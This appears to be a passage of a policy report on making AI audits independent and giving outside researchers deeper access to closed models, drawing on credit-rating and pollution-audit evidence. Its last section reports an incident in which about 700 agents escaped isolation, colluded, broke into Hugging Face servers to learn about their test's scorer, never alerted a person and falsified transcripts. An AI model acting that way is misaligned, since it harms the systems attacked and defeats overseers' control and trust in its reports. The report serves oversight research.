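S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade. Higher ratings aren't necessarily wrong, since S&P might have been too strict before, but an agency correcting for being too strict in general would probably have raised its other ratings too. The study is good evidence that who pays affects the rating, though the effect was modest.

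### Rating shopping

Rating shopping, in which an issuer seeks several ratings and uses the most favorable, can mislead investors even if every agency is honest. Suppose each agency independently has a 25% chance of rating a bond too high, a 25% chance of rating it too low and a 50% chance of getting it right. If an issuer asks three agencies and publishes only the best rating, the chance that this rating is too high is 1 − 0.75³, or about 58%.

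Issuers can't easily shop for ratings on ordinary American corporate bonds, because Moody's and S&P rate nearly all of them whether or not the issuer pays. The agencies can do this because public companies publish their accounts. Shopping is easier with complex products such as collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which are pools of loans or bonds that a bank divides into slices called tranches. Losses fall on the lowest tranche first, so the top one can get an AAA rating even if many of the loans in the pool are risky. An issuer can prevent an unwanted rating of a CDO by withholding the details of the pool.

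Closed AI models resemble CDOs in this respect, because outsiders can't publish an unsolicited finding about their activations.

Ichimura (2009), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, discusses research by the economists Benmelech and Dlugosz, who found that by January 2008 agencies had downgraded CDO tranches with only one rating more often and more severely than those with more than one. This is consistent with issuers seeking no further ratings once they had found a generous agency, but tranches with a single rating may also have differed in other ways.

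### Adjustments before the 2008 crisis

*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) examined how one leading agency rated 916 CDOs. The agency used a statistical model to calculate how much of each CDO deserved an AAA rating, and its staff could then adjust the result. Issuers wanted the AAA tranche to be as large as possible.

In their 2009 draft, Griffin and Tang report that 84% of the departures were upward. On average, staff added 12.1 percentage points to the share of a CDO rated AAA. They added the most where the model was least favourable. In the lowest-scoring fifth of CDOs, staff raised the AAA share from the 42.6% supported by the model to 69.4%, while in the highest-scoring fifth they added almost nothing.

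Neither experienced managers nor insurance against losses, which could have justified these additions, explained the pattern. CDOs with larger additions also suffered worse downgrades later. The agency had also relaxed its AAA standard in practice, and until April 2007 over 90% of the AAA tranches met only its standard for AA. Griffin and Tang estimate that if the agency had followed its model and standards, the AAA tranches would have had an average rating of BBB and been worth about 20% less.

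None of this proves that the staff were trying to please issuers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reviewed more than two million emails and found little beyond a few embarrassing ones. Staff may have believed the model was too harsh. But the draft describes a process that put pressure on them. Banks had free access to the agency's software, so they often knew the likely result before they asked for a rating. If a bank and the agency disagreed, the bank could pay a small fee to end the contract and try another agency.

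An interpretability auditor will also need judgement, since a probe's score rarely settles a question. The auditor could publish the original score, the final conclusion and the reason for any difference between them, so that readers can spot a pattern like this one.

### Reputation and competition

Defenders of the issuer-pays model reply that ratings are worthless if nobody trusts them, so an agency that gives a lenient rating to earn one fee risks a reputation for leniency that could destroy its whole business. A former Moody's executive said in 1995 that "what's driving us is primarily the issue of preserving our track record".

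Becker and Milbourn cite a 2003 study by Covitz and Harrison, which found that concern for reputation outweighed conflicts of interest at Moody's and S&P. The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) argues that issuer-pays gives a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. It points out that even among mortgage securities and CDOs, products with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years. That shows the agencies put the products in roughly the right order, but they could have done so while rating nearly all of them too high.

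Reputation may also depend on how profitable the business is. In the typical industry, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings grew from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007, but its growth varied widely between industries. Becker and Milbourn used this variation to study how competition affected the two older agencies, Moody's and S&P, and found that they gave higher ratings where Fitch had a larger share. For a typical difference in Fitch's share, the increase was modest, equivalent to raising about one company in five by a single step, such as from A− to A.

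The ratings also became less informative. Companies that S&P rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high. Becker and Milbourn's preferred explanation is that competition reduces an agency's future profits, so it has less to lose by damaging its reputation.

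Fitch didn't choose its industries at random, so it might have grown fastest where defaults were hardest to predict. But companies' accounts predicted defaults just as well in the industries where Fitch grew fastest, which counts against this explanation. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) later re-examined the question, and American research as a whole is inconclusive. Becker and Milbourn themselves cite a study of insurance ratings in which a second agency improved the quality of ratings. More AI auditors therefore won't necessarily make audit reports more accurate, especially if developers can choose among them.

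### Owners, long relationships and other payers

Ownership, like fees, can bias a rating. After Moody's became a public company in 2000, two shareholders held about 23.5% of it between them. *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) found that Moody's gave more favourable ratings than S&P did to companies in which those shareholders had large investments. An AI auditor whose investors also own shares in a developer would have a similar conflict of interest, even if the developer paid it nothing.

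In *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, Mählmann (2011) found that companies that had been with a rating agency longer got better ratings than otherwise similar companies but were no less likely to default.

Charging investors instead of issuers doesn't remove the conflict of interest. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds offering higher returns. A high rating lets investors hold such bonds while avoiding the usual capital requirements. Similarly, a hospital or bank that needs a favourable audit before it can use an AI model might prefer a lenient auditor.

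### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to fix these incentives comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit by a private firm. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to measure the plant's air and water pollution three times a year. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, although a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

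Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system over two years. They randomly chose about half of 473 plants for the new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
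2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

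Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made back-checks at plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that only 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the colleges found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges'. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the audit readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

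Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. The improvement was incomplete, because 39% of auditors' particulate readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

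The plants then reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the researchers' network, puts the reduction at 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator, which rarely punished small violations severely but often threatened to close the worst polluters or cut off their electricity.

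It is unclear how much each part contributed, because every plant in the new system got the whole package and there were too few plants to test the parts separately. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Auditors also became more accurate at plants under the old system after a recent back-check at another of their plants, which suggests that back-checks helped too. Neither comparison was randomised, so other changes may have contributed.

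### When shading a report pays

A simple model shows why the parts are hard to separate. Suppose an auditor cares only about money and is deciding whether to shade a report, meaning to make it kinder than the evidence. Shading pays when

F > p × L

where F is the future fees the auditor would lose by being honest, p is the probability that someone catches the shading, and L is what the auditor would then lose.

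Suppose a client will bring an auditor $2 million in future fees if it is happy with the audit. If the auditor shades its findings to please the client, it has a 5% chance of being caught, which would cost it $10 million in fines and lost business. The expected loss is $0.5 million, less than the fees it would keep, so the auditor has a financial incentive to shade its findings.

If auditors are assigned at random, the client can no longer reward an auditor with another audit. Suppose this reduces the fees at stake to $0.2 million, the value of other work the client might offer. Back-checking 20% of reports raises the chance of being caught from 5% to 24% (1 − 0.95 × 0.80), if every back-check detects shading.

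| Arrangement | Fees at stake | Chance of being caught | Expected loss | Auditor's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client chooses, no back-checks | $2 million | 5% | $0.5 million | Shade |
| Assignment only | $0.2 million | 5% | $0.5 million | Report honestly |
| Back-checks only | $2 million | 24% | $2.4 million | Report honestly |
| Both | $0.2 million | 24% | $2.4 million | Report honestly |

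Either measure alone is enough here, so a researcher who saw only the first and last arrangements couldn't tell which measure had made the difference. Duflo and colleagues had much the same problem.

Using both is still safer. With assignment alone, a secret payment of just over $0.3 million would make shading worthwhile again, whereas with both the client would have to pay over $2.2 million. Back-checks alone would fail if the client were worth $3 million, or if strong competition made the auditor's reputation less valuable and so lowered L to $6 million. Accuracy pay helps because shading would also cost the auditor a bonus.

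Real auditors may also bias their reports unintentionally. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that people can't stay impartial when deeply involved in a client's interests. But the Gujarat firms that worked under both systems reported more honestly under the new one, so better incentives can improve reporting a lot even if some unconscious bias remains.

### Remedies that stalled and one that spread

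After the financial crisis, the US came close to trying assignment for credit ratings. In 2010 the Senate voted for Senator Al Franken's proposal to create a board that would choose which agency gave a complex financial product its first rating. The final law, the Dodd-Frank Act, required the SEC to study the idea first, and the SEC never set up the board. One objection to such a board is that agencies have less reason to do good work if they get it by lottery. The Gujarat experiment addressed this problem by checking auditors' work and paying them for accuracy.

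Financial auditing has a similar history. Three former SEC chairmen supported requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress left that requirement out of its 2002 reform, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives.

Since 2015, Gujarat has used software to assign environmental auditors at random across the state, and plants pay a fixed price. The research funder 3ie attributes the reform partly to unusual politics. A court had ordered the audits, citizens were angry about pollution, and industry, auditors and the regulator all agreed that the old system didn't work. The regulator had also helped run the experiment.

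In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that require auditors to be assigned at random. The rules leave the auditors' fees to later guidelines, and one clause still refers to audits that the company assigns. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that gaps in transparency and the division of authority could undermine the auditors' credibility.

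### A market with few buyers and few sellers

Only a handful of companies build frontier AI models, so an auditor would depend heavily on each one. If an auditor caught slanting a report would lose all its clients, then slanting one to keep a client pays whenever the chance of being caught is smaller than that client's share of the auditor's business. A chance just above 1% is enough to deter this when an auditor has 100 equal clients, but it has to be above one third when the auditor has only three.

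Working for free doesn't fully solve this. For a non-profit such as METR, losing access to future models could hurt as much as losing a fee would hurt a commercial auditor. A central pool would therefore need to come with guaranteed access, so that a developer couldn't shut out an auditor after a critical report. (Some proposals would have an outside body assign AI evaluators.)

Random assignment also needs enough auditors to choose from. The Gujarat experiment drew on 42 audit firms in its first year and 34 in its second. Far fewer organisations can do interpretability work on a frontier model, and conflicts of interest would rule out some of those, possibly including Goodfire, which has commercial ties to AI developers. If only three were left, each developer would get the same auditor about every third time, but that would still be better than letting the developer choose.

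One advantage of having few auditors is that a developer unhappy with one has few others to try. Duflo and colleagues also think auditors have more reason to protect their reputations in a concentrated market, though they doubt this is enough without oversight. In *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), they found signs that Gujarat's better auditors earned more and that their clients received fewer costly penalties. They suggest that these auditors used their reputations to shield selected clients from the regulator. A respected interpretability auditor could do the same for a developer.

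Reputation is likely to be a weaker safeguard in interpretability than in credit ratings. A default shows that a high rating was too generous, although it may take years to happen. If an auditor wrongly reports that a model has no hidden goal, no one may ever discover the mistake.

Back-checks would also be harder. When an engineering college measures the same chimney with the same instruments, a large difference from the auditor's reading is suspicious. But two honest interpretability teams can disagree because they chose different layers or training examples. If a back-check caught shading only half the time, the chance of being caught in the earlier example would fall from 24% to 14.5%, and shading would be profitable again unless the client could no longer choose its auditor.

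A better test might be to give auditors some models with known flaws among the real ones and see who finds the flaws. Duflo and colleagues cite a similar theoretical proposal, in which the person paying for monitoring secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. Researchers have already built suitable models for auditing games. Pay for accuracy could depend on the results, although an auditor might recognise a planted flaw and work harder on that model.

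The length of an assignment also matters. Duflo and colleagues suggest terms of more than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as an auditor of an AI developer certainly would. Mählmann's results are a reason to limit how long the relationship lasts.

Without rules on who can audit, developers could choose a lenient auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the White House's September 2026 accord with AI companies for requiring independent assessments without defining independence or who is qualified. Two companies could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and might benefit from stricter rules, but the evidence from credit ratings supports the criticism.

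## Ways to give outside researchers access to closed models

Auditors can't study a closed model's activations unless the developer gives them access, even if they are independent and well paid. Publishing the weights would give every researcher access, but criminals could download them too, and nobody could undo the release. Most proposals therefore keep the weights on the developer's servers and let outsiders work with the model under set conditions, an arrangement called structured access.

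### From product release to research access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) proposed structured access as a safe way to release AI systems. People would use a model at arm's length, usually through a cloud service, and the developer would limit what they could do with it and prevent them from bypassing those limits by modifying or reverse-engineering the model. Preventing this is awkward for interpretability research, which consists largely of reverse-engineering models and modifying their activations. GovAI's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* suggested giving researchers special logins with deeper access than customers have.

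In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) studied what access researchers needed. They sorted access into five kinds: sampling a model's outputs, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals, modifying its internals, and getting background information such as the training data. They then looked at how often published safety research used each kind and interviewed AI researchers about how access affected their work.

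Researchers who test models' behaviour could mostly manage with sampling, though they preferred to fine-tune the model first. Others had dropped projects, including studies of behaviour that appears only in the most capable models. Without details of a model's design and training, researchers could often report what it did but not why. Interpretability was among the fields that needed the most access, because it often requires both reading and changing a model's internals.

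Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers build a "research API", an interface for outside research. It would offer output probabilities, fine-tuning, more information about each model, and families of related models to compare. It would also keep old versions available, which matters for interpretability because a probe trained on one version may not work on the next. But the core features did not include access to activations. Bucknall and Trager thought access to internals could become essential if interpretability matured, and the researchers they interviewed disagreed about how attainable that was.

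### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) proposes three access levels (ALs) for testing whether a model could help with serious harm such as a cyberattack. The levels also determine what interpretability work is possible.

| Level | What the outsider gets | What an interpretability researcher could do |
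|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Inputs and outputs, written reasoning, partly trained versions, and versions without safety training | Study how behaviour and written reasoning change during training, but not the internals |
| AL2 | Also output probabilities, fine-tuning on the outsider's own data, and descriptions of the company's tests | Use probabilities to look for lies, or fine-tune the model to bring out hidden behaviour |
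| AL3 | Also full activations and gradients, and a detailed breakdown of the training data | Train probes and sparse autoencoders, steer the model, and look for the source of a behaviour |

The levels also set a minimum of 20 working days, and longer for AL3. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. A week leaves little time to train a sparse autoencoder, let alone check what its features mean.

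It is unclear whether AL2, the grey-box access level, includes activations. Charnock and colleagues classify observing some activations as grey-box access but omit it from their list for AL2. When the defence think tank RUSI adopted the levels in May, it included selected activations in AL2. A company could therefore promise AL2 access and still withhold the activations needed to train a probe. Any agreement with an interpretability researcher should list the layers and operations it allows, not just name a level.

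Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for frontier companies, but they consider AL3 experimental. When they wrote, no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access to a closed model.

### What developers fear

Developers worry most about theft of the weights, since a thief would have the whole product and could remove its safety training. After Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, RUSI).

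A rival can also copy a model by training another model to imitate its outputs, which is called distillation. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have distilled OpenAI's models. Deeper access reveals more with each query. For example, researchers have used output probabilities to work out the length of a commercial model's lists of activations, a detail companies usually keep secret.

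A leaked trade secret, such as a model's design, could save a competitor a lot of money, because by one estimate better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. An auditor who works with several developers could also unintentionally pass know-how from one to another. Training data can include users' private material, which data protection law may forbid the developer to share.

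### How strong the objections are

Hurel and colleagues drew on 39 experts to rate the risks of each kind of access. They rated the risk of model theft as medium even for someone who can only query a model, because that person could train another model on its outputs (distillation). A company that sells access to the public already accepts that risk.

They rated the theft risk as high for anyone who can read a model's internals. But they put weights and activations in the same category, and they based the high rating on direct theft of the weights. Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes, and a researcher exports one averaged list of 8,000 activations for each of 3,000 transcripts. At 2 bytes per number, the export is 48 megabytes, about 1/40,000 the size of the weights. The activations, and even the length of each list, could still reveal something about the model's design, but a cap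 on exports would prevent anyone from smuggling out the weights in one experiment.

Write access, the power to change a model's internals, got the highest ratings overall. This category has a similar problem because it combines steering, which ends with the run, with permanent changes to the weights. Steering a separate copy doesn't affect customers, although the steered copy might help with requests that the model would normally refuse.

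Hurel and colleagues reject blanket restrictions and recommend controls that other industries already use, such as expiring passwords, activity logs, access limited to one task, and contracts that forbid distillation. Google funded their work, so the conclusion that companies can manage these risks does not come only from people who want access. However, the ratings are expert judgements, few of the incidents they draw on involved outside evaluators, and nobody has good figures on how often evaluators leak.

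Privacy is a bigger obstacle when researchers want to trace a behaviour to the training data than in most interpretability experiments, where they can write their own prompts and don't need customers' conversations. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) suggests differential privacy, which adds random noise to results so that they reveal very little about any one record. This would work for counting how many training examples pair English prompts with Russian answers, but not for reading the examples.

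### What auditors need to hide

Auditors, like developers, have information they want to keep private. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) describe a mutual privacy problem, which arises when the developer and the auditor each require some information that the other wants to keep private.

In a probe experiment, the first overlap contains the activations, and the second may contain the auditor's test prompts. The developer doesn't directly need the prompts, but it may want to monitor the auditor's work to make sure it stays within the agreed limits. If the developer sees the prompts, it could train the model to do well on them. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen, whose cars detected the official emissions test and ran their pollution controls properly only during the test.

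One criticism of proposals for secure access is that most protect only the developer. One proposed interface would require the developer to view and approve all the auditor's code. Some companies promise certain customers not to keep their data, but an auditor may have no way to verify this.

### Technical options

| Option | What it protects | What it prevents the researcher from doing | Main costs |
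|---|---|---|---|
| Interface that returns selected activations | The weights | Tracing computations through layers the interface leaves out | Building it, and revealing some of the design |
| Remote experiments on a hosted model | The weights, if the host restricts the code | Running code that the host forbids | Computing power and code review |
| Secure on-site room | Weights, documents and training data | Taking data away, or working from home | Travel, vetting and supervision |
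| Secure hardware enclave | The developer's weights and the auditor's tests | Studying models too large for the hardware | Special chips, and trust in their maker |
| Cryptographic proof of the model used | The auditor against a swapped model | Nothing, but it gives no access by itself | Heavy computation |

An interface that returns activations from one layer is enough for a probe. According to Tlaie and Farrell, layer-by-layer access also lets researchers use sparse autoencoders and, if they can write to that layer, steer the model. Tracing a circuit requires access to more of the model.

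Remote experiments are more flexible. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an American research service, hosts large open-weight models for this purpose. Researchers use a library called NNsight to write a short program specifying which activations to read or change. The service runs the program inside the model and returns the results. This mainly saves researchers computing power, since anyone can download the weights of these models. A developer offering the same service for a closed model would be running outsiders' code alongside the model's weights, its most valuable asset, so it would have to restrict the commands or inspect the code.

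Tlaie and Farrell prefer on-site work because it gives the developer full control over sensitive material and allows thorough study. But they think it is hard to arrange internationally, since governments may see foreign inspectors as spies. It also gives the auditor little privacy, because the test prompts run on the developer's machines.

An enclave is a sealed-off part of a processor that even the machine's operator can't normally look into. Before sending in any secrets, each party can use a process called attestation to check a signed measurement of the code inside. A white paper from Irregular and Anthropic describes how this technique could protect both a model's weights and its users' data. An audit could use it too. The developer would load its model into the enclave, the auditor would load its private prompts, and only the agreed results would come out.

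Enclaves are not ready for this. In the demonstration that Bucknall and colleagues discuss, the auditor could see the model's architecture and run only a benchmark. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, current enclaves typically don't suit the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes. They also give limited protection against skilled physical attacks. The developer usually has physical control of the machine during an audit, so an enclave would protect the auditor's prompts better from a curious engineer than from a company determined to read them.

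### Proving which model answered

With most of these options, outside researchers have to trust that the developer loaded the right model. A developer might prefer that auditors test a cautious version while customers use a more helpful one. Giving each version an identification number would help researchers compare results, but the developer could still put the wrong number on a model.

A developer could use zero-knowledge proofs to show outside researchers that a model's answers come from a particular set of weights. The developer first publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights. With each answer, it then supplies a proof that the answer was computed using weights with that fingerprint. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

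The drawback is that full proofs are slow. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, 2026) reports that they take hundreds of seconds per query for a model with billions of weights. That is far too slow for a commercial chatbot, but perhaps not for an audit. At 300 seconds each, proofs for 3,000 transcripts would take one machine just over ten days. Frontier models are probably much larger, so their proofs would take longer, although recent work has been closing the gap, according to the workshop report.

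Anchuri proposes a check that needs less computation because it samples only parts of the calculation, but it gives a weaker guarantee. In another of Anchuri's schemes, two competing servers run the same calculation. If their answers differ, a checker can repeatedly halve the calculation to find the step where they diverged, then recompute only that step. For a calculation with a million steps, this takes about 20 rounds. But at least one server has to be honest, and a developer would have to let someone else hold a copy of its weights, which it wanted to avoid.

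An even simpler method is to repeat some of the work. If a server falsified 300 answers and a checker recomputed a random 1% of all its answers, the checker would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of catching at least one false answer. But AI chips can add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next, and the tiny rounding differences can change the output. Researchers have built a prototype that deals with this problem.

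Anthropic has made the most public progress. It committed to building a prototype of "provable inference", which would tie each output to a specific set of weights. A 19 October update to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reported that the prototype runs on the company's production systems. While developing it, Anthropic began cryptographically signing all its internal token traffic, which exposed one rare and harmless fault. The company now calls the project "inference verification" because it thinks high assurance doesn't always require a proof.

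This is useful progress, but the project is meant to protect Anthropic's systems from tampering, and the update mentions no way for outsiders to check the results. An auditor would need either a proof that anyone can verify or an independent party to run the checks.

Even a perfect proof of which weights are running would not show that a researcher is testing the model as it normally behaves. When Anthropic released Claude Fable in June, its system card described a classifier that looked for people using the model to develop frontier language models, which the terms of service forbade. According to Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity*, when the classifier detected such use, the model's behaviour would silently get worse. Some interpretability research might look like forbidden development, so a researcher could test a degraded model without knowing it. If the degradation came from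 hidden instructions or steering, the weights would be unchanged and their fingerprint would still match. Auditors would need a proof that covers everything that affects the answer, and that covers the activations as well as the final text.

### A probe experiment from start to finish

Suppose a university researcher wants to know whether a probe can detect when a closed model is lying, including about its developer. The researcher has 6,000 labelled transcripts and plans to train the probe on 4,000 of them and test it on the other 2,000, half of which contain lies.

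| Stage | What happens | How the developer could influence the result |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The researcher proposes the experiment and the developer decides whether to allow it | Refuse an awkward question, or delay until the model is out of date |
| Setup | The developer loads the model and opens one layer | Load another version, or choose a layer where lies are hard to detect |
| Submission | The researcher uploads transcripts and code, and security staff review them | Learn the test and prepare the model for it |
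| Run | The servers record activations, then train and test the probe | Supply activations from another input or model |
| Screening | Staff check that the results don't reveal the model's design | Withhold revealing details on security grounds |
| Release | The researcher writes a paper and the developer reads the draft | Ask for redactions, or hold up publication |

Screening could change what readers conclude even if nobody alters a number. Suppose the probe catches 810 of the 900 ordinary lies in the test but only 20 of the 100 lies about the company. If the staff release only the overall rate, readers will see that the probe caught 83% of lies but not that it missed 80% of those about the company. The staff could have a legitimate reason for this rule, because detailed results reveal more about a model than an average does. The researcher and the developer should therefore agree before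 the run which figures the staff will release, including separate rates for each kind of lie.

The researcher could also use a fingerprint of the weights to detect a swapped model, and could ask for several layers instead of one. False activations are harder to catch, since even the auditors with the most access in the experiment by Goyal and colleagues did little better than chance at spotting substituted answers.

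Bucknall and colleagues suggest using a neutral intermediary who can see the whole process. The intermediary could hold the test transcripts, check the code for attempts at theft, and screen the results. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) also recommends that policymakers create an independently mediated access programme. If the intermediary also chose the projects, the developer could no longer refuse awkward ones, which no enclave or proof can prevent. The developer would have to give up some control, and both sides would need to trust the intermediary.

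Keeping the developer at a distance can also limit what auditors find. After an early audit by the group now called METR, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that a developer can give auditors more information about the model without seeing their tests. In the example, Anthropic's own researchers might know which layer works best for a lie probe, and could tell the auditors without reading the transcripts.

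### Legal protection

Researchers who study closed models without an agreement can get into trouble. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) found that leading companies' terms of service prohibit independent research into the most sensitive flaws, which deters good-faith researchers as well as malicious users. A US government report, NTIA's *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties*, adds that researchers could face claims for breach of contract or copyright.

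A safe harbour is a company's promise not to punish researchers who follow agreed rules, such as reporting a dangerous flaw to the company first. Mozilla also asks companies to fast-track appeals from researchers who have content moderation problems, since researchers can't finish their work while their accounts are suspended.

A safe harbour alone would do little for interpretability, because permission to test a chatbot doesn't give researchers access to its activations. It would help people like peralice, who studied Fable 5.2 using only text. Researchers with deeper access need similar protections in their contracts, including the right to publish unflattering results. Tlaie and Farrell say that confidentiality agreements should not weaken protections for whistleblowers.

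### What researchers can use now

Anyone can experiment on open-weight models, including through hosted services. Access to closed models is patchy. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, launched in February 2026, gives vetted security researchers more permissive models, but only for cybersecurity. OpenAI and Anthropic have given the British and American government institutes several versions of their safety classifiers and details of how the safeguards work. A few organisations now have staff inside AI companies.

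Hurel and colleagues wrote in May that companies still decide on access case by case, with no shared international standard. No leading developer appears to have a standing programme that lets ordinary academics apply to run the probe experiment described above. Anthropic has promised a policy proposal by 15 December on how governments can support deeper access for independent evaluators, including who pays them and how to protect their independence.

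## What happened when outside evaluators worked inside AI companies in 2026

Outside evaluators have mostly tested closed models from outside the companies that make them. OpenAI has supported such tests on early versions of its models since GPT-4. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol this way. The model cheated openly, which METR found somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed the cheating and would probably notice worse behaviour too. If later models cheat less, they may have improved or learned to evade the monitoring, and METR thinks nobody can tell which without deep access to a company's internal systems.

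OpenAI's communications and legal teams also had to approve METR's post. METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that they would check only for confidential information, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

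Outside evaluators gained more access to AI companies during the year. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR later worked on OpenAI's premises and with Anthropic's confidential data, and in November OpenAI announced pilots with four organisations.

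### The Hugging Face investigation

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July, three outsiders spent six days at OpenAI studying why. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt came from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They describe the work and its limits in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

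The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test they were taking encouraged the misbehaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question. The other six resemble questions METR had proposed earlier for such investigations. The agreement left out three of METR's other questions, including how the behaviour arose in training. It also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and of OpenAI's own investigation.

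Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the team to look only at 7 to 13 July. METR says the agreed period was 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts it reviewed date from 7 July or later. OpenAI covered the days before and after in its own report, which METR did not see before publication.

About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Most sought information about the automated scorer of their cybersecurity test. They knew that the attack was outside their task and sometimes voiced ethical doubts, but the doubts rarely stopped them, and none tried to alert a person.

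The investigators began with about 285 transcripts chosen by OpenAI, which had found them by searching for signs of an intrusion. That search could have missed agents that behaved differently. After the investigators pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a broader set. By the end they had reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, and had substantially revised their report, giving the public a fuller account than the planned two-day visit would have produced.

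They also tested whether the broader set was complete by picking 100 of the agents' messages at random and looking for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. If agents missing from the set had written 5% of the messages, a random sample of 100 would have about a 99% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of including at least one of theirs.

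An interpretability auditor could do something similar by picking random jobs from a developer's computing records and asking to see each result. This would help uncover analyses that the company ran and then dropped, but only if the records were reliable. In this case, OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, and the investigators had no direct access to its systems.

The investigators could not query the main model involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model and closed it to its own researchers too. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant the investigators couldn't rerun the model to test an explanation or study its activations, so they based their account of the agents' motives on what the agents wrote and did.

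Another weakness in the evidence was that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long. Copies of that model had taken part in the incident. The AI readers made mistakes that the team didn't catch for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One described a plainly deceptive act in innocuous terms. METR saw no sign that Sol had lied but wasn't confident that it would have noticed. Agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, though only in small, obvious experiments as far as the team could tell.

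METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the project's scope and terms. The private report quoted the agents' raw reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 quotations, so METR paraphrased others. METR says OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions except what the report notes.

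METR also admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected its decisions during drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. The admission is good evidence that an evaluator can feel pressure to please a company that pays it nothing, as the credit rating research would suggest. It also makes METR more believable, since few auditors disclose such pressure.

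### METR's reviews at Anthropic

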